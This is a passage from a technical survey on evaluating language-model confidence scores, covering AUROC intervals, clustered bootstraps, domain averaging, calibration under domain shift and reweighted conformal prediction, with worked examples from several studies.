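The package described in *pROC* draws 2,000 bootstrap samples by default and uses the standard deviation of the differences in AUROC to calculate a p-value. It resamples right and wrong answers separately, so every sample has the original number of each. If 5 of 250 answers are wrong and all answers are resampled together, about 0.6% of samples contain no wrong answers.

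Looking at whether two separate intervals overlap is a much weaker test. Suppose two estimators have AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.80 on a test set with 100 wrong and 1,150 right answers. Their separate intervals, 0.70 to 0.80 and 0.75 to 0.85, overlap. If the correlation is 0.8, however, the interval for the difference is 0.02 to 0.08, which excludes zero. An unusually hard sample of questions lowers both AUROCs together, so much of the uncertainty cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In symbols,

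$$\text{Var}(A_1 - A_2) = \text{Var}(A_1) + \text{Var}(A_2) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A_1, A_2).$$

Treating the two AUROCs as independent drops the last term and gives an interval of −0.02 to 0.12. Hanley and McNeil's 1982 table of sample sizes also leaves out this term, so it applies only to separate groups of subjects. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) added a correction for the correlation. DeLong's test estimates the covariance from the same shares as the variances, and is a quick alternative to the bootstrap when all answers are independent.

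### Several answers from one document

Questions about the same contract or patient are not independent. If a model misreads one scanned record, it may get six questions about that record wrong with similar confidence, and those six errors contain less information than six errors from different records.

An AUROC interval can be much wider when whole books are resampled instead of individual paragraphs. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tested whether OpenAI's models recognised the original text of paragraphs from programming books among paraphrases. They used AUROC to measure how well this recognition separated books published before the end of a model's training data from books published after it. For GPT-4o, the paragraph-level AUROC was about 0.63, based on 10,962 paragraphs from 24 books. Resampling paragraphs gave an interval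 of 0.62 to 0.65, while resampling whole books gave 0.50 to 0.75, about eight times as wide.

The wider interval is the credible one because all paragraphs in a book had the same label and only five books belonged to the later group, so the smaller class had only five independent members. One book could therefore change the result noticeably. *Building Green Software* was labelled unseen even though draft chapters had been online before the cut-off, and leaving it out raised the AUROC computed from book averages from 0.79 to 0.86. Repeating an evaluation with each document left out in turn is an easy way to check how much the result depends on any one document.

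The same study shows the benefit of pairing. Averaged by book, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.82 on paywalled text, with an interval of 0.60 to 0.96, and 0.64 on free previews, with an interval of 0.36 to 0.93. These intervals overlap, but a paired bootstrap over books gave a difference of 0.18 with an interval of 0.02 to 0.38, which excludes zero. Rosenblat and colleagues still treat this result as secondary, because the difference was not significant when they compared neighbouring passages. A paired interval accounts for sampling error but does not identify the cause of a difference.

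There are two ways to resample groups. The cluster bootstrap draws whole documents with replacement and keeps all their answers. The hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the answers within each drawn document. Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation of the area under the ROC*, compared both with the ordinary bootstrap in simulations of a blood test on 100 pigs, with six samples from each. When pigs differed substantially, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true AUROC only 55% to 82% of the time. Cluster bootstrap intervals contained it about 94% of the time in every setting. Hierarchical intervals contained it 94% to 97% of the time when pigs differed substantially, but about 99% when they barely differed, so in that case the intervals were wider than necessary. The cluster bootstrap is therefore a sensible default. The evaluator usually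 has to specify the groups, because standard software resamples individual observations.

For a paired comparison on clustered answers, only step 2 changes. The evaluator draws documents instead of rows and keeps every answer, label and score from each drawn document.

### Seeds, datasets and repeated tests

Running an evaluation with five random seeds on 250 questions produces 250 clusters of five answers, not 1,250 independent answers. The standard deviation over seeds measures variation from the method's own randomness, for example in sampling answers or training a probe, but omits the uncertainty from having only 250 questions. An AUROC reported as "0.75 ± 0.01 over five seeds" could still have a standard error of 0.057 if only 20 of the 250 answers are wrong.

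To account for uncertainty from the choice of questions, the evaluator can draw bootstrap samples of the questions, compute the AUROC for each of the five seeds on each sample, and average the five values. The spread across seeds is worth reporting separately because a deployed system may run only once. If the answers also change with the seed, each run needs its own correctness labels.

Reworded versions of one question form a cluster too. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, had language models rank 20 items, such as books or news stories, for each user. They tested how well eight uncertainty scores detected rankings whose top ten missed the item the user had chosen. One part of the test had 20,000 rankings, made up of five versions of each of 4,000 cases, so the bootstrap resampled whole cases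 and kept the five versions of each together. It also resampled each dataset separately and used the same resampled cases for all eight scores.

An interval built by resampling users applies only to the language model tested, so it cannot show whether one confidence score will still outperform another on a different model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best of Wu and colleagues' scores was Top10Mass, which uses the probability that the model gives to its own top ten items. Its AUROC was 0.628, with an interval of 0.611 to 0.644, compared with 0.546 for the second-best score. With Qwen3-8B on the same 4,000 cases, the order reversed, with AUROCs of 0.447 for Top10Mass and 0.559 for the other score.

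Large comparisons produce false positives by chance. Ten estimators make 45 pairs, and comparing every pair on four datasets takes 180 tests. If all ten were equally good, about nine tests would have a p-value below 0.05. Holm's correction limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/180, the next with 0.05/179 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Since the first threshold is below 0.0003, differences measured on small test sets will rarely pass it. Choosing one baseline in advance and comparing the other estimators with it on one average over the datasets is better, because it takes only nine tests.

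Picking the estimator with the highest measured AUROC also biases its score upward. In the example with 20 wrong answers, suppose ten estimators all have a true AUROC of 0.75 and their measured AUROCs correlate at 0.8. The highest measured AUROC will be about 0.79 on average. An unbiased estimate of the chosen estimator's AUROC requires new answers.

Some studies openly skip the correction. *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors* used a test set of 50 patients, 12 with malignant tumours, and reports uncorrected p-values because it had too little statistical power. This is reasonable for a study that aims to estimate performance and doesn't claim that one model is better. The paper's 50,000 bootstrap samples make the ends of its intervals more stable, but they all draw on the same 12 malignant cases.

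### Averages over domains

A mean over domains gives a domain with five errors the same weight as one with 500. Suppose an estimator has the following results, with 500 correct answers in each domain and standard errors from the symmetric formula.

| Domain | Wrong answers | AUROC | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 500 | 0.80 | 0.014 |
| Contracts | 50 | 0.72 | 0.038 |
| Patient notes | 5 | 0.55 | 0.129 |

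The single AUROC that summarises these domains depends on the method of averaging.

| Average | Weights of trivia, contracts and notes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.69 |
| Precision-weighted mean | 87%, 12%, 1% | 0.79 |
| Hierarchical mean | 51%, 39%, 10% | 0.74 |
| All pairs within domains | 90%, 9%, 1% | 0.79 |

The simple mean gives all three domains equal weight, which may be what the reader wants. But patient notes, with five errors, account for 91% of the mean's variance. The mean's standard error is 0.045, three times that of the estimate for trivia alone.

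The **precision-weighted mean** averages the domains' AUROCs, weighting each by one over its squared standard error. It is the most precise estimate if all domains have the same true AUROC. If they differ, the result mostly reflects the AUROC on trivia. It can also fail badly on small domains. If the five errors on patient notes all ranked below every right answer, the AUROC would be 1 and the estimated standard error 0, which would give that domain infinite weight.

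The **hierarchical mean** assumes that true AUROCs vary between domains, with a variance $\tau^2$ estimated from the data. The weights are $1/(\text{SE}^2 + \tau^2)$, so no domain can dominate just by being large. Here a standard estimate of $\tau$ is 0.06, though three domains are too few to estimate it well. The model also pulls uncertain domains towards the mean, which raises the estimate for patient notes from 0.55 to 0.71. That 0.71 isn't evidence that confidence works on patient notes, because most of it comes from trivia and contracts.

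The last average counts every pair of a right and a wrong answer from the same domain, so a domain without errors contributes nothing to it. AUROC is undefined in such a domain, and software that computes a simple mean may silently leave the domain out. Two models could then be averaged over different sets of domains, and the stronger model would lose those in which it made no mistakes. Replacing the missing value with 0.5 would penalise the stronger model instead. An evaluator should compare averages over the domains in which every system has both right and wrong answers, and list the other domains with their accuracy.

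One estimator's lead over another can depend on how results are averaged across datasets. Wu and colleagues had 1,312 rankings for users who rarely chose popular items, and 870 of these were rankings of news stories. With all the rankings pooled, Top10Mass had an AUROC of 0.547, compared with 0.527 for a score based on small changes to the input. A simple mean of the four datasets' AUROCs widens this lead from 0.02 to 0.07, but on news alone Top10Mass was behind by 0.02. A report should therefore list each domain's AUROC, interval and number of errors beside any average.

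### Testing a change between domains

A lower AUROC on the target domain is not yet evidence of a decline. Suppose an estimator scores 0.80 on source data with 500 right and 500 wrong answers, and 0.75 on target data with 230 right and 20 wrong ones. The two sets of answers are independent, so their variances add up:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{0.014^2 + 0.057^2} = 0.058.$$

The change in AUROC from source to target is −0.05, with an interval of −0.16 to 0.06, so the data are compatible with anything from a severe loss to a small gain. More source answers would barely narrow the interval, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 20 errors in the target. The evaluator can compute this interval by bootstrap, resampling each domain separately and subtracting the source AUROC from the target AUROC in every draw.

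Claims that one estimator withstands a shift better than another need a further subtraction. If a probe beats the token score significantly on source data but not on target data, its advantage may be unchanged, because the target test may simply have too few errors. The quantity to test is

$$(A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{token}})_{\text{target}} - (A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{token}})_{\text{source}}.$$

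Each bootstrap draw resamples the source and target answers once, computes all four AUROCs and records this number. The resulting intervals treat the trained probe as fixed. Drawing conclusions about the training method also requires retraining the probe on resampled source data.

### Differences between two language models

The task of separating correct answers from errors is the same for two estimators applied to the same answers, but it differs between two language models because each makes its own errors. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that AUROCs for detecting errors "cannot be directly compared between different models".

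Suppose a better model replaces one of the ten invented answers, the wrong one with a confidence of 0.30, with a correct answer at 0.95. The other nine answers and scores stay the same. The AUROC falls from 0.667 to 0.619 because the corrected error was the easiest to detect, and the remaining errors are harder to separate from right answers.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) compared 523 image classifiers and found a rank correlation of 0.03 between AUROC and accuracy, so AUROC did not generally favour the weaker models in that set. The classifier with the highest AUROC was also the fourth most accurate. But a correlation near zero across many classifiers does not rule out large effects in a particular pair, such as a model and its successor.

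Even when two models make different errors, each model's AUROC still measures how well its confidence separates its own errors from its correct answers. The paired bootstrap also still works if each row holds one question with both models' labels and scores. To compare the confidence scores alone, the evaluator can have both models score the same fixed set of answers, for example with P(True), so that the labels are identical. Selective risk at the planned coverage is more useful for choosing which model to deploy, because it accounts for the errors that the better model avoids.

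## What happens to confidence when the text changes

An early test of confidence on unfamiliar text used selective prediction. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) fixed the accuracy of the accepted answers and measured how many questions a system could still answer when half of them came from another source.

Their model was BERT, an older language model that answers questions by selecting part of a supplied passage. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each test set combined 4,000 new SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of five other collections, such as questions about news stories or trivia with web snippets. They took 2,000 labelled examples of unfamiliar text from a different one of the five, and averaged the results over all 20 pairings.

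"Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift" compared BERT's own probability for its answer with the score from a calibrator, a small classifier trained to predict whether the answer was right. The calibrator used seven numbers: the lengths of the passage and the answer, and BERT's five highest probabilities.

| Confidence score | Questions answered at 80% accuracy | Questions answered at 90% accuracy |
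|---|---|---|
| BERT's probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD alone | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and one other collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

More than two thirds of the gain at 80% accuracy came from training a calibrator at all, and the rest came from the unfamiliar examples. These figures compare only rankings, because each uses the best threshold for the test set. A deployed system has to choose its threshold without the test labels.

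BERT's probabilities did badly because the same probability corresponded to different accuracy on different text. Among answers with a probability of 0.6, about 80% were right on SQuAD and about 45% on the other collections. When all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all from the other collections, BERT's probability did about as well as the calibrator. The problem was therefore mainly in comparing answers across domains, as with pooled AUROC.

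Exact-match scoring overstated the number of confident errors. Kamath and colleagues read 100 highly confident answers that it had marked wrong in one pairing of datasets, and found that 62 were acceptable alternatives or differed from the reference answer only in where the selected text began or ended.

Later studies cover more kinds of confidence score and test models that write their own answers. They create a known source domain by fine-tuning the model, or by fitting a probe or recalibration map on one dataset and testing it on another.

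### Names in filings, news and tweets

*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) covers the task of finding the names of people, organisations and places in text. The source domain was 1,014 sentences from US company filings. The test data were 299 other sentences from filings, 300 from financial news and 300 tweets on general topics.

A BERT tagger labelled each word directly. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small generative model, wrote the names as a list in JSON, a format made of brackets, quotation marks and field labels. Four of its five scores came from token probabilities:

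- The **sequence score** is the length-normalised probability of the whole output.
- The **mean token score** is the plain average of the same token probabilities.
- The **span score** is the length-normalised probability of the tokens in one name.
- The **type score** does the same for the label, such as "organisation".

The fifth was self-consistency, the share of five samples that contained the name with the same label. The table gives AUROCs for separating right names from wrong ones, averaged over three training runs.

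| Score | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT tagger's probability | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 |
| Sequence score | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| Mean token score | 0.823 | 0.666 | 0.605 |
| Span score | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Type score | 0.492 | 0.536 | 0.511 |
| Self-consistency | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |

For Qwen, the sequence score worked best on filings, but the span score was better on news and tweets. On tweets, the 95% intervals for AUROC did not overlap (0.594 to 0.656 for the sequence score and 0.695 to 0.748 for the span score). On news, the gap was no larger than the variation between training runs. A team that chose its estimator on filings, as a fair test requires, would have picked the sequence score, and its AUROC on tweets would have been almost 0.10 lower than with the span score.

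Self-consistency hardly changed, but it started much lower than the other useful scores, and an estimator that starts low can look robust simply because it has less room to fall.

The study also tested selective prediction on whole sentences. Among the 40% of filing sentences with the highest span-based confidence, fewer than 2% contained an error, compared with 34.3% of all filing sentences. On news, the error rate fell from 58.8% to between 15% and 25% when the system accepted only a small share of sentences. About 95% of tweets contained an error, and no confidence score identified a usefully large group of error-free tweets.

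Some of the success on filings may come from sentences that contain no names, where an empty list counts as correct. The filings averaged just under one name per sentence and the tweets about two. The contrast is smaller for individual names. Dropping the 20% of names with the lowest span scores raised the share that were correct from 40.5% to 49.2% on filings, from 30.7% to 35.3% on news and from 30.8% to 36.6% on tweets.

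These results come from very small models trained on about 1,000 sentences. The tweets are not about finance, so they test a change of subject as well as style. The researchers also kept only the tweets whose names all fitted the three categories (628 of 2,807). The three test sets also differ in date and annotation rules. The results show that the ranking of estimators changed, but they do not isolate the effect of any one feature of the text.

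### Scores diluted by formatting

The paper attributes the sequence score's decline to dilution by formatting tokens. Once the model has learned the JSON format, it gives brackets and field labels a probability near 1 whatever the text is about. These tokens make up most of the output, so they mask low probabilities in the name. On tweets, the mean sequence score stayed above 0.9 even for wrong predictions.

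Suppose each output contains 19 formatting tokens, each with a probability of 1, and one name. The wrong name is a single token with a probability of 0.5. The right name has four tokens, each with a probability of 0.8.

| | Span score | Sequence score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name, 1 token | 0.50 | $0.5^{1/20} = 0.966$ |
| Right name, 4 tokens | 0.80 | $0.8^{4/23} = 0.962$ |

The formatting tokens shrink a gap of 0.30 to almost nothing and put the wrong name slightly ahead. This reversal depends on the names having different lengths. If the wrong name also had four tokens, each at 0.5, its sequence score would be 0.886 and the right name would stay ahead. When every output has the same number of name tokens and the same number of formatting tokens, dilution is a strictly increasing map, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. Sentences with several names cause a further loss because all the names in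 one output share a single sequence score.

Dilution cannot be the whole explanation, since the filings outputs contained the same formatting and the sequence score did best there. Formatting tokens may also carry useful information on familiar text, though the study did not test this. For example, after each name the model either closes the list or adds another name, and its probability for that choice could indicate whether the list is right.

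The case for the span score is weaker still with a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. From filings to tweets, its span score fell from 0.819 to 0.638 and its sequence score from 0.764 to 0.637. The span score lost more and had no advantage left on tweets, although the paper describes the sequence score as degrading most steeply. This model was trained only once, so small differences are unreliable. It is still worth computing token scores over the answer alone as well as over the whole output, because this requires nothing extra.

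### Agreement on the same wrong answer

Self-consistency had the lowest ECE of Qwen-0.5B's confidence scores on all three kinds of text, between 0.10 and 0.12. But ECE is an average across bins, and on news and tweets the reliability curve turned down in the highest-confidence bin, so near-unanimous agreement between samples was a poor sign of a correct name. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model repeatedly mistook prominent capitalised words for people or organisations in all five samples, so a rule that accepts only unanimous answers would not catch these errors.

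Drawing more samples from a model gives a more precise estimate of how often it repeats an answer, but it does not correct a mistake that the samples share. A model that learned a pattern from filings can misapply it to tweets in every sample.

The same weakness affects methods that learn from agreement. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) presents BASC, which needs no correctness labels. The model answers each question in a calibration set twice, and BASC records only whether the two answers agree. The share of agreements among many answers with similar scores estimates their average self-consistency, even though a single pair gives little information about its question. BASC fits an isotonic map from the score to agreement, after which the model needs to answer each new question only once.

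BASC can apply this map to the ordinary token score, or it can train a probe to predict agreement from the model's activations and apply the map to the probe's output. Both versions guarantee calibration only to self-consistency, and only when new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration set. A model's confident, repeated errors pass into the learned score, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

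### Maps and probes that fit the source

The BASC experiments compare a map fitted on the same dataset with one fitted on a different dataset. For mathematics, the different-dataset map is fitted on one of two problem sets and tested on the other. For question answering, it is fitted on one kind of question (science, trivia or web) and tested on another. The table gives ECE, averaged over several reasoning models.

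| Score | Maths, same dataset | Maths, other dataset | Questions, same dataset | Questions, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token score, no map | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token score with BASC map | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| BASC probe with map | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Self-consistency, 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

The first and last rows are controls because they don't depend on the calibration data, and their ECE hardly changes between columns. The second row shows the harm from transferring a calibration map to a different problem set. In mathematics, the transferred map was worse than no map, but on question answering it was still a clear improvement over the raw token score.

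The probe's calibration transferred better than the mapped token score's in both task groups and when the researchers changed the language of the mathematics problems. The comparison doesn't show whether the probe's ranking also transferred, because it includes only ECE and Brier scores, and better calibration alone could explain the lower Brier scores.

A probe can fail under shift because it has learned features that identify the source instead of features of correct answers. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, passage length was one of the calibrator's most useful inputs. Without it, the share of questions answered at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Longer passages contain more possible wrong answers, so length partly indicates difficulty. Typical lengths also differ between collections, so a calibrator can use length to recognise unfamiliar text.

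This cue helps only if the new collection resembles the unfamiliar one in the training data. Trivia and web-search questions, which both come with web snippets, helped each other most. None of the other collections helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts from short Wikipedia passages.

The evidence on transfer is therefore mixed. The linear probe transferred from RAGTruth to SQuAD performed close to chance, while the grounding probes stayed above chance on HaluEval, where wording cues may have helped. BASC's probe was trained on agreement instead of correctness, and its transfers were between fairly similar tasks. No study here varies the training signal and the distance between domains separately, so it remains unclear why some probes transfer.

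Another approach uses activations without training a probe on them. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) measure how much the question reduces the model's uncertainty about its answer at each layer. They add up these reductions and combine the total with self-consistency, weighting the two equally. They report the clearest gains when the calibration and test questions come from different fields.

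The evaluation measures how few candidate answers the method has to return at a given error rate, which is a different task from finding errors across questions. The method also rescales the activation part to run from 0 to 1 over the samples for each question. This helps to choose between answers to one question but removes much of the information about which questions are harder.

### When only the error rate changes

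Calibration can fail under shift even when a confidence score barely separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The clearest example is a baseline in *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), which trained reasoning models on mathematics problems with numerical answers. One 30-billion-parameter model learned to state its confidence before it started to reason, and its training target was the share of its attempts at the problem that succeeded. The model stated nearly the same confidence each time, and its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.57 on every test set.

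| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | Gap between accuracy and a constant 0.805 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (source) | 0.828 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| GPQA, hard science questions | 0.614 | 0.190 | 0.191 |
| TriviaQA | 0.621 | 0.183 | 0.184 |
| SimpleQA, hard factual questions | 0.049 | 0.756 | 0.756 |

A constant confidence of 0.805 reproduces all four ECE values almost exactly. The model looked well calibrated on mathematics because its usual confidence happened to be close to its accuracy there. Its confidence stayed the same elsewhere, even though its accuracy changed.

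Fine-tuned models with very high confidence follow the same pattern. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on the harder questions in ARC-Challenge. Its accuracy was 79.8% and its ECE was 0.183. When they fine-tuned it on ARC-Challenge instead, its accuracy was 81.3% and its ECE was 0.172. If the error is all overconfidence, average confidence (accuracy plus ECE) was about 98% in both cases. Nearly all of the miscalibration therefore comes from the harder questions rather than the change of training set.

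Without the second model for comparison, a reader could easily blame distribution shift for the rise in ECE from 0.065 on ARC-Easy to 0.183 on ARC-Challenge.

Xie and colleagues' remedy, EUA-Cal, is based on the observation that confidence is best calibrated early in fine-tuning. They save a copy of the model from that stage and penalise the final model for moving too far from the copy's probabilities. A second penalty uses the copy's internal representation of each answer class. On ARC-Challenge, the method reduced the ECE from 0.172 to 0.036 with training data from ARC-Challenge, and from 0.183 to 0.093 with training data from ARC-Easy. The reduction was therefore about two thirds as large when the training data came from the other set. The study gives no AUROC for the language models' answers, so we cannot tell from it whether the method preserves rankings.

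### A different mix of easy and hard questions

The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose a model answers 90% of look-up questions and 50% of calculations correctly, and gives every look-up a confidence of 0.9 and every calculation 0.5. The table shows the effect of changing only the mix of questions.

| Look-ups and calculations | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 and 200 | 82% | 0 | 0.72 |
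| 500 and 500 | 70% | 0 | 0.74 |
| 200 and 800 | 58% | 0 | 0.63 |
| 0 and 1,000 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |

Calibration is perfect throughout, but AUROC rises slightly and then falls to chance. The scores rank answers only by question type, so they stop being useful for ranking when one type dominates. One type often dominates specialist collections because their creators filter out the easy questions. A lower AUROC on such a set does not mean the estimator has become worse on any particular type of question.

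The answer format can also lower AUROC. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing is right a quarter of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model in the CALIBER study had an accuracy of 38.2% on GPQA. If it either knew the answer or guessed evenly among the options, it would know about 18% of the answers and get another 21% right by luck. Even a score that perfectly separated knowing from guessing would then have an AUROC of only 0.73, because it couldn't distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. At an accuracy of 58%, the same calculation gives 0.88. Mathematics problems with numerical answers and open trivia questions are much harder to answer correctly by guessing.

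### Whether rankings survive better than probabilities

A confidence score might still rank answers well on new text even if its numbers become wrong. CALIBER allows a direct test of this because Finlay and colleagues report metrics for both ranking and calibration. Their main method trains a model to state two numbers. Before reasoning, the model estimates how often it would solve the problem, and after answering, it estimates the probability that this particular answer is right. The table uses the second estimate, and its last column gives the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy on that test set.

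| Model and test set | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics (source) | 0.780 | 0.806 | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.630 | 0.809 | 0.082 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| 7B, GPQA | 0.382 | 0.585 | 0.093 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.050 | 0.669 | 0.296 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
| 30B, mathematics (source) | 0.817 | 0.797 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.150 |
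| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.570 | 0.857 | 0.111 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.580 | 0.731 | 0.025 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.049 | 0.673 | 0.399 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

The TriviaQA results support the claim. The smaller model's AUROC was the same as on mathematics while its ECE tripled, and the larger model's AUROC rose while its ECE grew fivefold. On GPQA, the smaller model's ranking got much worse along with its calibration, and its Brier score was slightly worse than that of a constant confidence. The larger model's calibration on GPQA was almost as good as on mathematics, although its AUROC fell by 0.066.

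That last fall could be chance, because GPQA has only 198 questions here. If each question counts as one independent answer, the AUROC of 0.731 is uncertain by about 0.07 either way. The smaller model's fall of 0.22 is too large for sampling error to explain, though guessing could account for part of it. Finlay and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep by its ECE and AUROC on the mathematics test questions, so the source results look somewhat better than they would on new problems.

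On SimpleQA, both metrics got worse, calibration far more than AUROC. Both models answered about 5% of the questions correctly, and a constant confidence of 0.05 would have had a much lower Brier score than the models' own scores did. Those scores still ranked answers better than chance.

The financial study contains the clearest evidence against the claim. From filings to tweets, the BERT tagger's AUROC fell from 0.922 to 0.615, but its ECE improved from 0.102 to 0.074. The share of names it got right fell from 67% to 35%, and with an ECE that low, its average confidence must have fallen by roughly as much. Yet its confidence scores separated right names from wrong ones much less well on tweets. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would have concluded that the scores were still reliable.

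Some changes that break calibration leave AUROC intact. One is prior-probability shift, where the share of correct answers changes but the distribution of scores within the correct and incorrect groups does not. A badly transferred recalibration map also keeps the answers in the same order, except where it creates ties. Formatting effects, repeated errors, source cues and a new mix of questions can all change that order, so AUROC may change too.

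A training choice can improve calibration without improving AUROC much. Finlay and colleagues swapped the training targets of their two confidence statements, so that the confidence stated before reasoning had to predict whether one particular answer was correct. The original targets gave lower ECE in all six comparisons outside mathematics, by 0.03 to 0.23, but higher AUROC in only four, by at most 0.03.

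### Reweighting the source data

If target labels are not available, an evaluator can try to make the source data resemble the target. Density-ratio reweighting gives each labelled source question $x$ the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)},$$

which is how much more common that kind of question is in the target than in the source.

In the example with look-ups and calculations, suppose the source has 800 look-ups and 200 calculations, and the target has the reverse. Each look-up gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and each calculation gets 0.8/0.2, or 4. Accuracy on the source data is 82% without the weights and 58% with them, and the weighted figure matches the model's accuracy on the target.

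Real questions don't come in two labelled types, and nobody can estimate how probable every possible prompt is. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, therefore convert each prompt into 384 numbers with a sentence-embedding model, which places prompts with similar meanings close together. They train a classifier to tell source prompts from target prompts, and its output gives the weight:

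$$w(x) \approx \frac{P(\text{target} \mid x)}{P(\text{source} \mid x)} \cdot \frac{n_{\text{source}}}{n_{\text{target}}},$$

where $n_{\text{source}}$ and $n_{\text{target}}$ are the numbers of prompts the classifier saw from each domain.

They use the weights in conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers and aims for the set to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For multiple-choice questions, the standard method works as follows:

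1. For each labelled source question, compute 1 minus the model's probability for the right option.
2. Find the value that about 90% of these numbers do not exceed.
3. For a new question, return every option for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than that value.

If the value is 0.85, for example, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. The guarantee holds when the source and target questions come from the same distribution. The reweighted version changes only the second step, giving more weight to source questions that resemble the target questions. It also adds an imaginary question with an infinite number and a weight equal to the largest in the source data. This makes the sets larger when a few source questions have most of the weight.

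Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on a multiple-choice benchmark with 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. With the standard method, every model's answer sets contained the right answer less than 90% of the time on some pairs, and several models fell below 90% on more than half the pairs. Reweighting raised the median rate for every model and helped most where the standard method fell furthest short, but it made the sets modestly larger.

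The method needs a batch of unlabelled prompts from the target, so it cannot help with the first question from a new field. The source also has to contain enough questions like those in the target. If the target consists of patient notes and the source contains nothing similar, reweighting can do little. The usual measure of this overlap is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. In the example it is about 308, so the 1,000 labelled answers provide only as much information as 308 equally weighted ones.

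The hardest condition to meet is that similar prompts must have similar confidence behaviour in both domains. Suppose the model gets only 30% of the target's calculations right because they involve unfamiliar units. Target accuracy is then 42%, but the estimate from the weighted source data is still 58%. Unlabelled prompts are not enough to detect this error. An embedding that groups questions by topic may also place an easy and a hard question about the same drug close together.

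Reweighting can correct a threshold or a recalibration map, but applying one new threshold to the same scores leaves their ranking unchanged, so a new threshold would not restore the BERT tagger's ability to find wrong names in tweets. Lin and colleagues measure how often the answer sets contain the right answer, but they do not measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

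BASC is another way to use unlabelled target questions. Because agreement needs no human labels, an operator can fit the map on the target itself, though this requires two answers per question. Fitting on the target avoids the transfer losses in the earlier table, but consistently wrong answers will still receive high confidence.

Labelled data from the target collection make a larger difference. When Kamath and colleagues used such examples, training BERT on them and taking its plain probabilities worked better than using them to train a calibrator. The area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.164 with the first method and 0.179 with the second (lower is better). When the examples came from a different unfamiliar collection, the calibrator worked better.

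The financial study recommends a separate check for severe shift before applying any confidence threshold, and sending strongly unfamiliar text straight to human review, but it did not build or test such a check. Kamath and colleagues argue against rejecting all unfamiliar text, because BERT still got 40% to 50% of the answers right on most of the other collections. Each recommendation fits its own data. Reviewing everything adds little unnecessary work when 95% of tweets contain an error, but it wastes a lot of the reviewers' time when nearly half the answers are right. Choosing between them requires estimating the model's accuracy on the new text, usually by labelling a small random sample.

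## Confidence on medical, legal and other specialist text

Specialist test sets usually differ from general ones in both subject and difficulty, so either could cause a low AUROC. The most informative comparisons keep one of the two roughly constant. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* stays within medicine and compares licensing-exam questions with questions meant for specialists.

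The study tested Qwen2.5-32B on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. MedQA comes from the US licensing exam and has four options per question. The medical part of MMLU-Pro has three to ten options, and MedXpertQA has ten. The confidence score was the margin, which is the model's probability for its chosen option minus its probability for the runner-up.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Accuracy with retrieved documents | AUROC |
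|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

The researchers wanted to test adaptive retrieval, in which software fetches documents only when the model's confidence is low. Documents helped most on MedXpertQA, but confidence there gave almost no indication of which answers were wrong.

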